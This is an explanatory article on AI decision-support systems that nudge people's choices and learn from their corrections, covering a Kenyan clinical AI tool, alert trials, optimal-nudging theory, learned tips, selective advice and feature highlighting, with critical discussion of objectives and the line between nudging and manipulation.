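# AI systems that nudge human decisions and learn from human corrections

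## Decision support, nudges and human feedback: the basic arrangement

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the final decision. Doctors use one when a drug warning appears on their screen, and judges use one when they read a computed risk score before a bail hearing. The advice influences the person, who can accept, change or reject it, and whoever runs the software can use those responses to improve it. The advice therefore affects how useful the responses are for improving the software, and the responses affect how good later advice is.

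*How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023) traces the idea of decision support systems to a 1971 definition of them as interactive computer systems that help people apply data and models to unstructured problems. The paper separates traditional systems whose workings a user can follow, such as a dashboard of website traffic, from AI-powered ones such as recommenders and chatbots, which adapt more and are harder to inspect.

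### One full cycle

A four-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer on duty, thought he had a cold. In Kenya, clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see primary care patients alone. Then, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a yellow box on her computer displayed advice to check the boy's heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem and started treatment.

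The clinic chain Penda Health built AI Consult, its decision-support software, on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When a clinician leaves a completed field in the electronic record (the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs), the record system sends the model everything typed so far, along with local guidelines and worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green produces a tick. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her plan unchanged. If she changes the plan, the model runs again on the new version.

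The next step is the outcome, which isn't always observed. Njeri's patient got a specialist's diagnosis, but most visits have no result that clear. Penda phones patients after eight days to ask whether they feel better, but about 60% of the visits in the 2025 study have no recorded answer. Among patients who answered, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

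A randomised trial of AI Consult was inconclusive. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which overstates the result, since the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the trial's co-authors told the station that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A system like this collects thousands of clicks a day but very few informative outcomes, which greatly affects what it can learn.

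The last step is to update the system, which people did by hand at Penda. Staff surveyed the clinicians, held online roundtables and watched them work at every clinic, then rewrote the model's instructions so that it would not ask for tests the clinics could not run. In early testing, red alerts had fired too often over gaps in the patient's history, so the team set a more lenient threshold. Nobody retrained GPT-4o on the clinicians' responses. Other systems are retrained on what their users do, so they can be updated without anyone reading the users' complaints.

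### Which parts of the advice are nudges

Choice architecture is the way options, defaults and information are arranged for the person choosing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any part of that arrangement that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be cheap and easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. They called their approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is good for them but lets them go their own way. Defenders add that no arrangement is neutral, since a shop has to put something next to the till and a ranked list has to put something first.

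Nudges are common in decision support. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that combined a default, an interruption, deliberate timing and a small demand for justification. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. Orders for a drug and a blood test were already ticked. The drug order might be 5 mg of lisinopril, for instance, if the patient was not taking a drug of that type. To get past the window, the doctor had to accept, ask for a reminder at the next visit, or pick a reason for declining.

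Orders in line with the alert's recommendation were more common in the group that saw the alerts than in the group that did not (49.9% against 34.6%), even though doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. Some doctors apparently closed the alert and then did roughly what it recommended, so clicks inside the alert don't capture the nudge's full effect.

The defaults also had an unwanted effect. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake, and one patient wrote in to ask about losartan on a medication list, a drug the patient had never taken. The alert offered an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist but left that option unticked, and no doctor signed an order for one. The missing tick may not be the reason, since a referral is a bigger step than a blood test, and Samal and colleagues think the start of a visit was the wrong time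 to suggest it.

Timing can determine whether advice has any effect. Penda first tried running its model only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, which made it awkward to change. The same advice was more useful when it appeared as the clinician left each field. Ranking and highlighting are subtler ways to influence decisions. The order of search results affects which sites people open, and a chart can draw attention to options that fit the user's stated goal.

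A compulsory pop-up barely fits the definition of a nudge, since a nudge has to be easy to avoid. One doctor in the kidney trial wrote in the comment box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's name for such an alert). The alert left all of that doctor's options open, but it took up time and caused annoyance.

An open recommendation is a different kind of borderline case. Suppose the screen shows a recommendation for lisinopril and the blood pressure readings that support it. A doctor who reads the reasons, finds them sound and prescribes the drug has responded to an argument. On Thaler and Sunstein's wide definition, the message might still count as a nudge, because it is part of how the choice is presented to her and predictably affects what she does. A narrower definition, which Pedrazzoli and colleagues quote from the nudge researcher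 Pelle Hansen, requires that a nudge work through people's biases, routines and habits. By that definition, the recommendation is a nudge only to the extent that the doctor follows it because a machine produced it (automation bias) or because agreeing is quicker than thinking the decision through.

Pedrazzoli and colleagues place nudging somewhere between rational argument and manipulation. They compare it to a shop assistant, who can sell a jacket by explaining why it suits the customer or by flattering him. The same sentence on a screen can work in either way, depending on who reads it and how tired they are. In principle, a trial can separate the effect of the nudge from that of the information by keeping the content fixed, varying only its position, colour or timing, and measuring the resulting shift in choices. The Kenyan trial and the kidney trial instead each compared a whole package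 with nothing. Samal and colleagues credit their success partly to behavioural economics, but their design cannot show how much of it came from the nudges and how much from the information.

A boost, by contrast, improves a person's own ability to decide. Teaching doctors to read test statistics is a boost, whereas pre-ticking the right test for them is a nudge. One tool may do some of each. At Penda, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and they may be right. But the model has access only to the notes, so part of the drop could come from clinicians learning to write notes that avoid a red response. The effect of a boost should also last after the tool is removed, and these figures come from a period when the tool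 was still running.

### Overrides and corrections

An override is a decision that changes or rejects the system's recommendation. In a review of 1,000 red-alert responses, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

A correction is any human signal used to change the system, such as an override, a stated reason, a label or a rating. Most overrides are never used this way. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found no stated reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which adds nothing to the override itself. Users typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were strings such as "CCCC".

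Even a legible reason for overriding an alert needs interpreting. In the kidney trial, one doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had once reacted dangerously to that class of drug, which is what a designer needs to know. Another wrote "Not PCP", so the advice may have been fine but had reached the wrong doctor. Others wrote "done" or "already discussed", so some of the rejections in the log are cases in which the doctor agreed. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about patients' home medications that fired when physicians opened the checking process before the pharmacists had finished their part. A model trained to treat every override as disagreement with the advice would misinterpret most of these cases. *Why do users override alerts?* puts the share of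 alerts that users do not accept at roughly 90%, and uses a language model to summarise users' comments so that designers can see which complaint they are dealing with.

### Two loops

Engineers usually describe human involvement as a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person reviews, corrects or approves what an automated system does. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, object that this view makes the algorithm the main concern and uses people to improve it. They propose an "algorithm-in-the-loop" arrangement instead, in which the main concern is the human decision and the algorithm is there to improve it.

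If the human decision is what counts, testing the model alone is not very informative. Green and Chen, two Harvard researchers, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of pretrial release, and showed some of them a computed risk score. When the score was higher than the worker would otherwise have predicted, it had a 25.9% stronger influence on predictions about black defendants than on predictions about white ones. An audit of the score could not have found this disparity, because it arose in how people used the score. The participants were laypeople, not judges, and Green and Chen caution that such experiments are no substitute for studying real courts.

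A system that nudges people and learns from their corrections has to treat human judgement as both flawed and reliable enough to learn from, which is awkward. Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions bring in algorithms because human judgement is poor, then ask the same humans to catch the algorithms' errors. The warning is weaker where humans and algorithms make different mistakes. For example, Njeri could hear a heart murmur that the model could not, while the model flagged a heart rate that she had overlooked.

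### Optimal for what

A decision can be called optimal only relative to a stated objective. That objective is usually accuracy, the person's own goals or the organisation's goals, and Penda's figures show how much these can differ even in a well-run clinic.

The first measure is accuracy, meaning agreement with ground truth, the correct answer regardless of what a person or model decided. Physicians who rated visit notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. OpenAI funded that study and employs several of its authors, but the later trial, which had a separate panel, also found better diagnoses and treatment plans. Ground truth here is expert opinion, and the experts often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22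 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The patient's goal is presumably to get well, and neither study detected a difference in that. In a clinic, "the person's own goals" could mean the doctor's or the patient's, since the doctor uses the software and the patient lives with the result. One doctor in the kidney trial, for example, wrote "Pt refuses", meaning that the patient refused.

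Penda's management tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and the rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool while it stayed at 40% in the other. The rate measures agreement with the software, so it is only as useful as the red alerts are accurate. For diagnosis, the alerts were informative, though physicians still found errors in less than half of the visits left in red (46.2%, compared with 20.5% of those left in green). For the choice of tests, the colour had no apparent relation to errors, so obeying those alerts would have improved the metric, possibly without improving care.

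Other standards concern how people reach a decision. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) proposes three: people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, they should judge its performance and their own correctly and rely on it accordingly, and they should use it without bias. In their experiments, almost every way of presenting the algorithm met the first standard, but none met the other two. Designers therefore have to choose among objectives, or weight them, before they can compute a best recommendation, and people disagree about whose goals should count.

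### Where the two halves come from

The study of steering grew out of behavioural economics and an older tradition of decision aids. Penda used such aids before it used any language model. It built decision trees into its records and, within a year, alongside other quality improvement work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The study of correction comes from machine learning, where researchers train models on labels that people supply or on people's choices between two outputs. They can use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that estimates how good an action is.

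Behavioural economics and machine learning start from nearly opposite assumptions about what a choice reveals. Behavioural economists think people's choices depend on how the options are arranged, which is why nudges work. Much of machine learning treats a choice as noisy but usable evidence of what the person wants or knows. That assumption is harder to justify when the same system nudges people and learns from their choices. For example, when a doctor signs a pre-ticked drug order, the record shows that she accepted the recommendation, but not whether she would have chosen the drug herself.

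## How a system chooses what to recommend, when and in what form

Designers usually choose nudges by judgement and adjust them after watching people use them, as Penda's staff did with the timing of their alerts. Software can also choose nudges, but it needs a model of how the person decides, a list of changes it may make and a measure of success. It then searches for the change that scores best on that measure. This takes far more information about the person than designing a nudge by hand, and some of that information will be wrong.

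### Optimal nudging

*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) gives a general method for choosing nudges. It starts from resource-rational analysis, a theory in psychology which assumes that thinking takes effort and that people weigh this effort against its benefits about as well as they can. On this theory, someone who misses the best pension plan may be acting rationally, because comparing all the plans may take more effort than she expects it to be worth. A nudge can help her by making the most useful parts of that thinking easier.

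The first of the recipe's four steps is to model her deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action changes the current state and brings a reward or a penalty. The states here are her beliefs, rather than situations in the world as is usual, and the actions are pieces of thinking, such as looking up a price or working out a consequence. Each piece of thinking carries a penalty but refines her beliefs. When she stops, she takes the option that looks best, and her reward is what that option is actually worth on average.

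The second step is to define which changes the system may make. Callaway and colleagues let the system reduce the effort a piece of thinking takes, but never raise it or push it below zero, and they set a fixed limit on the total reduction. Without that limit, the best nudge would be to make all thinking effortless. On a doctor's screen, the system might put a kidney test result beside the drug order instead of three clicks away, and the limit would reflect how little fits there.

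The third step is to state an objective, a formula that scores the outcome of each possible change. The fourth is to search for the change with the highest score.

Suppose a person must choose between A, which is worth 10 points for certain, and B, which is worth either 16 or 2 with equal probability. If she chooses without inspecting B, she takes A and gets 10. If she inspects B first, she takes it when it is worth 16 and otherwise takes A, which gives her 13 on average. Inspection is therefore worth 3 points to her. If inspecting B deducts 4 points, she is right to skip it. If a nudge reduces the deduction to 1, she inspects B and ends up with 12 on average, a net gain of 2.

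Callaway and colleagues write down three objectives that a designer could use:

- the probability that she chooses a particular action, *P*(choice = *a\**)
- the expected value of whatever she chooses, *E*[value of choice]
- the expected value of her choice minus the cost of her thinking, *E*[value of choice − thinking costs]

In the example, the nudge raises the second measure from 10 to 13 and the third from 10 to 12. The third can also rise without the second, since making it easier to find something she would have looked up anyway saves her effort without improving her choice. The first measure depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants her to choose B and knows that B is worth 16, the designer should reduce the effort of looking it up, because she will then always choose B instead of never choosing it. A designer who wants her to choose A should leave the effort at 4,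 so that she never finds out whether B is better.

All three cases use the same model of the person, allowed changes and search, and differ only in the formula for the objective. Callaway and colleagues used the third objective and describe the others as trivial to implement. They consider the explicit formula an advantage because it lets people inspect the purpose of a nudge and could let users choose how the system nudges them. It also means that a tool built to help people choose well needs very little change to sell them something, which raises ethical questions about who sets the objective.

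The recipe also assumes that the system knows the truth about the options when it picks the nudge. In the example, a system that knows B's value can cut the cost only when B is worth 16. This raises her average from 12, when the cost is always cut, to 12.5, because she no longer pays to inspect a bad option. But a person who noticed this pattern would take the discount as a sign that B is good and choose B without looking. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such inferences.

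### The Mouselab experiment

To test the method, Callaway and colleagues used Mouselab, a task from the 1980s in which mouse clicks represent steps in a person's thinking. Participants chose among six gambles, each with three possible payoffs, and the colour of a ball drawn from a simulated lottery machine determined which payoff they received. Some payoffs were visible from the start. Participants could reveal each of the others by clicking on it one to four times, losing one point per click.

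Uncovering every payoff in a problem cost 36 points on average, and the researchers could reduce that by 6 points. In half of the problems, the algorithm placed the reductions where they would most help someone who weighs each click as if she had to choose straight afterwards. This simplified model is much quicker to compute than the ideal strategy, and earlier work had found that it predicts behaviour in Mouselab nearly as well. In the other half, uncovering each of three randomly chosen payoffs cost 2 points less. The starting costs varied at random, so participants couldn't tell which ones the researchers had reduced.

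The 150 online workers in the experiment earned 89.66 points per problem with the algorithm's reductions and 81.55 with random ones, after click costs. With the algorithm's reductions, they chose better gambles (93.14 points against 85.54) and spent slightly less on clicks (3.48 against 3.99). The placement of the reductions therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show how much the nudges improved on leaving the task alone, because every problem had some reductions. The stakes were also tiny, at one cent for every ten points.

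A later experiment by the same three researchers compared the method with a simple rule of thumb, and *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports the results. Each problem began with six payoffs uncovered, three of them chosen at random. People earned 163 points on average when the other three were also random, 170 when they were the most extreme values in the table, and 175 when the algorithm chose them. Showing the extreme values, which requires no model of the person, therefore produced 7 of the 12 points that the algorithm added over random selection. A designer would have to decide whether the remaining 5 justify the work of building a model.

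Cherep and colleagues also gave the game to fourteen AI language models, though the nudge was designed for people. Many of the models benefited much as people did. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 172 to 177 to 180 points. GPT-4o Mini scored between about 130 and 138 no matter how well the uncovered payoffs were chosen. In a version of the task with a default option, people accepted the default 88% of the time, while four of the models accepted it every time.

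The hardest thing for the system to estimate about people is how much effort each piece of thinking takes them. Mouselab sets a price for every click, but nobody can directly measure the effort a tired doctor needs to recall a drug interaction, so a real system would have to infer it from her behaviour. If the inference is wrong, the system may waste its budget. In the example with A and B, if inspecting B really costs 7 points, a cut of 3 leaves the cost at 4 and the person still skips it. Callaway and colleagues reply that even a heavily simplified model may be enough for helpful nudges, if not optimal ones, but Mouselab can't test that claim because it gives the system the costs.

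### Learned tips

The same mathematics can be used for boosts. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* applies it to find the best rule of thumb for a task, so that people can learn the rule and use it themselves.

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, also look for rules worth teaching, but they find them in records of how people already work. They focus on jobs where each decision affects the next, so workers struggle to tell which decision caused a good result. For example, experienced doctors learn to order laboratory tests early in a visit. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but a doctor working alone may take years to discover it.

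Each tip in the system has the form "if the situation meets this condition, take this action". The algorithm scores tips with a function, *Q\**(*s*, *a*), which gives the total reward a worker can expect in situation *s* if she takes action *a* now and acts perfectly from then on. For each tip, the algorithm goes through the recorded decisions, substitutes the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and adds up the *Q\** values. It then picks the tip with the highest total. A tip scores well if it corrects mistakes that are common and greatly reduce the reward.

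The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the person will follow the tip, because it is hard to predict whether people will adopt a tip that no one has seen yet. It also assumes that following the tip won't greatly change which situations the person meets later. Without that second assumption, the researchers would have had to test every candidate tip on new people.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method in a game where players manage a virtual kitchen and must serve four burgers as quickly as possible. For each burger, workers have to chop the meat, cook the burger and plate it, in that order. The chef is good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. Players discover how long a worker takes only by assigning the job, and leaving a worker idle is sometimes better than giving them a job they do slowly.

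The records came from a first group of 355 people who played without tips. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,328 new players to one of four conditions: no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip that experienced players recommended most often, or a tip from a simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm tried to make players imitate perfect play without considering which of their mistakes mattered most.

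When the kitchen was fully staffed, the algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, compared with 20 for perfect play. Of these players, 35% played perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

The harder version removed the chef after two rounds, and the algorithm's tip became "Server should cook twice". Perfect play in the smaller kitchen requires this, but it is counterintuitive because the server cooks slowly and players had just learned to keep the server away from the grill. In the final round, 19% of players with this tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with this tip reached in their first.

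Experienced players had recommended "Server should cook once", which was a step in the right direction but too small. More people followed this tip than the algorithm's, though one player complained that "the server takes forever to cook." Compliance with the algorithm's tip started low and more than doubled over four rounds as players tried it and saw it work. They also learned parts of the best strategy that nobody had mentioned, such as having the server chop once, so the tip seems to have worked partly as a boost.

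The simpler algorithm's tip was "Sous-chef should plate twice". This is part of perfect play, yet players who saw it did worse than players who saw no tip. Plating comes at the end, when little time is left to save, and the bottleneck in this kitchen was cooking. Correct advice can therefore do harm if it draws attention to the wrong decision.

To produce a good tip, the system needs data on how people currently perform the task and what they should do instead. Bastani and colleagues chose a game for which they could compute perfect play. For real jobs, they suggest learning from the records of the best workers. That seems reasonable, but the tips would then include any of those workers' habits that suit only their own patients or customers. The method also produces one tip for the average person, so someone who makes unusual mistakes may get a tip she doesn't need. It also ignores how likely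 people are to follow a tip, which worked in the kitchen game because the counterintuitive tip was so valuable. If the gain had been smaller, a more believable tip might have done better.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Bastani and colleagues displayed their tip throughout the game. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked whether a system should sometimes withhold its advice. They looked at data from an earlier experiment on the pretrial-release task that Green and Chen used. People in that experiment estimated a defendant's risk, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 66% of cases the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% it was more accurate, and in about a third of those cases the person made it worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

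In Noti and Chen's system, the person first reads about the defendant and enters an estimate. A second model, which they call an advising policy, then uses the case, the algorithm's risk score and the person's estimate to predict whether the score is closer to the truth than the estimate. If it is, the person sees the score and can revise the estimate; otherwise, the first estimate stands. Noti and Chen trained this policy on 6,250 estimates made by 250 people in a previous study.

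They tested it on 1,096 online workers, each of whom assessed 50 defendants under one of five rules for giving advice. The table shows how often each rule correctly gave or withheld advice, and how well the workers then did. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared difference between the final estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. The last two columns count any estimate above 30% as "high risk".

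| When workers saw the risk score | Right call about advising | Quadratic score | Compliant defendants rated high risk | Non-compliant defendants rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 58.4% | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the learned policy predicted it would help | 74.1% | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
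| Only when it really was more accurate | 100% | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Nobody could use the last rule in practice, because it requires knowing how each case turned out, but it sets an upper limit on what better timing could achieve. The learned policy showed the score in only 37% of cases, and its users still did better than people who saw every score. They nearly matched the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80, and they beat it on a second measure of accuracy that penalises large errors less heavily.

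Compared with constant advice, the policy also greatly reduced the share of compliant defendants whom workers rated as high risk, but it raised the share of non-compliant defendants whom they rated as low risk from 41.8% to 51.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would have complied, compared with releasing someone who won't. The accuracy score weights the two errors equally, so a court that weighs them differently would need a policy trained on a different objective.

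Giving less advice may also have helped, since among workers who received advice at random, those who got less of it followed it more closely. Selective advice also preserved a judgment that people made well, the estimate of zero risk. Workers who never saw the algorithm's scores gave that estimate 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. The algorithm never gave a zero, and workers who saw all of its scores nearly stopped giving them. Under the learned policy, zeros still made up 11.0% of estimates.

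This system depends on predicting where a person tends to go wrong. Noti and Chen's policy learned this from laypeople working online, and judges presumably make different mistakes. If the policy mispredicts a judge's mistakes, it will stay silent when she needs help and interrupt her when she doesn't. The training data also labelled a case as worth advising on whenever the algorithm was more accurate than the person, but a person who dismisses good advice or overreacts to it won't benefit. Users may also come to read silence as approval, although the policy chose wrongly between advising and staying silent about a quarter of the time.

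Penda's AI Consult also interrupts clinicians only some of the time, but nobody trained it to predict whether an interruption would improve a particular clinician's decision.

### Fast and slow nudges

Noti and Chen's workers always gave their own estimate first. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) propose that software vary the order depending on the kind of thinking it is meant to encourage. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on habit, and slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes effort.

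The machine encourages fast thinking by showing its recommendation immediately. The person has no time to form her own view, so the recommendation acts as an anchor and she will probably accept it. To encourage slow thinking, the machine shows its recommendation only after she has made an initial decision, so that she has to compare the two if they differ. A third kind of nudge targets metacognition, a person's thinking about her own thinking. The machine again waits for her decision, then offers to show its recommendation and displays its confidence and past performance, so that she has to judge whether she needs help.

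In online shopping, for example, a fast nudge puts a product in the customer's basket. With a slow nudge, the system waits until she has added something and then suggests an alternative. With a metacognitive nudge, it asks whether she wants to see any alternatives.

A controller picks one of these nudges or leaves the decision entirely to the person or the machine. It chooses based on the machine's confidence, whether the machine or the person has done better on similar problems, and which values the designers want to support, such as speed, decision quality, human learning or human agency. If learning and agency matter, Ganapini and colleagues would reserve the fast nudge for cases where the machine is highly confident and has the better record.

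That rule is sensible if the machine's confidence is reliable. If it isn't, the rule does the most damage when the machine is confidently wrong, because the person then gets the least encouragement to check. The person's track record can also mislead. If most of her recent decisions followed the machine's recommendations, her record is weak evidence of how well she would do alone.

Ganapini and colleagues propose an architecture and list research questions. They describe their claim that a delayed recommendation triggers slow thinking as a conjecture based on other studies. Noti and Chen's experiment partially tests this, because workers in their constant-advice group also saw the recommendation after making an initial decision. On average, they moved only about a third of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. They may have weighed the two figures carefully and preferred their own, or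 they may have barely looked at the second one. The nudge would have worked only if they had weighed the figures carefully, and the data don't show whether they did.

### Accuracy now or learning later

A system that advises the same person for years also has to choose whether to work around her weaknesses or help her overcome them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice mathematically. In its main example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection, and an algorithm selects which test results she sees. Some of the doctor's beliefs about how much each test matters are wrong, but the algorithm has the correct values.

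Suppose that the true risk is a weighted sum of the test results, *y* = *c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …, where *aᵢ* is the true weight of test *i*, and that the doctor uses weights *hᵢ* instead. If the tests are independent and measured on a common scale, hiding test *i* adds *aᵢ*² to her average squared error, because she can't use the result. Showing it adds (*aᵢ* − *hᵢ*)², because she gives it the wrong weight. For a single decision, the algorithm should show a test only if showing it adds less error than hiding it.

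Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests, whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A doctor overrates the first test, giving it a weight of 0.8, reads the second correctly, and slightly overrates the third, at 0.15. Her error is 0.14 if she sees no tests and rises to 0.2525 if she sees all three. Showing her only the second and third gives the lowest error, 0.0925, even though it leaves out the most informative test. Similarly, weather apps show humidity instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to discomfort but means little to most people.

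The best choice of tests to show can change when the doctor learns from experience. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows her all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If it shows only the second and third, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because she never learns to read the first test. Showing only two tests gives a lower total error over two patients, but showing all three gives a lower total over three or more.

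Most designers would give a patient today more weight than a patient next year, so Noti and colleagues include a patience parameter, *δ*, between 0 and 1, and multiply the error for each successive patient by another factor of *δ*. In this example, with an endless series of patients, teaching the doctor about the first test is better if *δ* is above 0.64. They prove that, in general, the algorithm selects more informative tests when *δ* is higher or the user learns faster. They also prove that there is always an optimal plan that shows the same set of tests throughout, so a designer gains nothing by starting with the easy tests and introducing the hard one later.

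That last result depends on the model's simple assumption that a doctor's belief about a test gets closer to the truth the more often she uses it. Real doctors need feedback to learn this way, and, as at Penda, they often don't get it. A doctor who never finds out whether she was right could keep misreading the first test indefinitely, which would harm her patients.

The algorithm also needs estimates of the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and how fast she learns. Noti and colleagues show that it can tolerate errors in these estimates if some tests are clearly more worth showing than others, but that small errors can change which tests it selects if the tests are closely matched. Overestimating how fast she learns leads to a long period of mistakes, while underestimating it keeps her on the simplified version of the problem. Noti and colleagues note that hiding information to suit someone's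 understanding can look like either helpful simplification or manipulation, and that it is harder to defend when it leads a doctor to order invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

### Which facts to highlight

Noti and colleagues' best plan shows the same tests for every patient. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, let the selection depend on the case. Their algorithm examines a whole file, such as a job application, and highlights a few facts for the person who decides. They see two advantages over a plain recommendation. The person can combine the facts with what only she knows, and the facts remain true even if an unreliable language model selected them. Someone with other motives could still mislead her by leaving facts out.

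The effect of highlighting depends on how the reader interprets the selection. A naive reader updates her beliefs based on the highlighted facts and guesses the rest. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm picked those facts. If the summary of an application doesn't mention references, a naive hiring manager assumes they are about as good as the rest of the file suggests, while a sophisticated one works out what their omission implies.

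Guo and Spiess prove that a policy that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. An extreme case would be a tool that highlights a strong candidate's hobby and a weak candidate's home town. A manager who knows the code gets a perfect recommendation, but one who doesn't learns only the hobby or home town. Policies that are ideal for sophisticated readers can also be impractical to compute, even in simple settings.

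Designing for naive readers can also leave sophisticated readers far worse off than a policy made for them would. But sophisticated readers still do at least as well as naive ones would with the same highlights, and the computation is manageable as long as the number of highlights is limited. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for the naive reader. This seems right for most workplaces, where few users will ever study how the software picks its highlights. The recommendation also applies to the discounts in Callaway and colleagues' method, which assume a person who doesn't ask why a discount is offered.

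Guo and Spiess tested their approach in a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, each described by 44 characteristics including its price. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half, compared with highlighting the same ten for every home. It also did better than revealing all 43 characteristics other than the price, because a true but unusual detail may push a reader's estimate in the wrong direction, and the algorithm can leave such details out.

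The simulation involved no real people, and its simulated readers accurately understood how the characteristics of homes relate to each other. The algorithm in Guo and Spiess's model also sees the whole case before deciding what to show. A hospital's software could rely only on its own prediction of the diagnosis. If that prediction were wrong, the software might leave out the facts that would have led the doctor to question it.

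## How people respond to recommendations and nudges

Every method for choosing advice assumes something about how people will respond to it, for example that they will follow a tip or take highlighted facts at face value. Researchers check these assumptions by fitting models to individual decisions and by running trials that compare people with and without a nudge. Effect sizes vary considerably between trials, and few trials of algorithmic advice examine how the effects change as people get used to the software.

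### Advice as a change in weights

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models advice as changing how much weight a person gives each fact in a decision, an idea taken from Callaway and colleagues' work on optimal nudging. In the model, a person facing a yes-or-no question multiplies each fact's value (a number between 0 and 1) by the weight they give it, then adds up the results. They answer "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

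With immediate advice, the machine shows its recommendation and its confidence before she decides. Her total becomes

score = Σ (*wᵢ* + *s* · *c* · *δᵢ*) · *xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the value of fact *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight she would normally give it. The term *s* is +1 if the machine recommends "yes" and −1 if it recommends "no", *c* is the machine's confidence, from 0.5 to 1, and *δᵢ* is how far fully confident advice would shift the weight. Someone who trusts the machine has positive values of *δ*. Someone who distrusts it has negative ones, so its advice pushes her the other way.

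Suppose a case has two facts, each with a value of 0.5, and she gives one a weight of 1 and the other −1.6. Her unaided score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she says "no". Suppose also that *δ* is 0.5 for both facts, so fully confident advice would move her score by 0.5. If the machine recommends "yes" with a confidence of 0.9, her score rises by 0.45 to +0.15 and she changes her answer. If its confidence is only 0.55, her score rises by 0.275 to −0.025 and she still says "no". Her tipping point is a confidence of 0.6.

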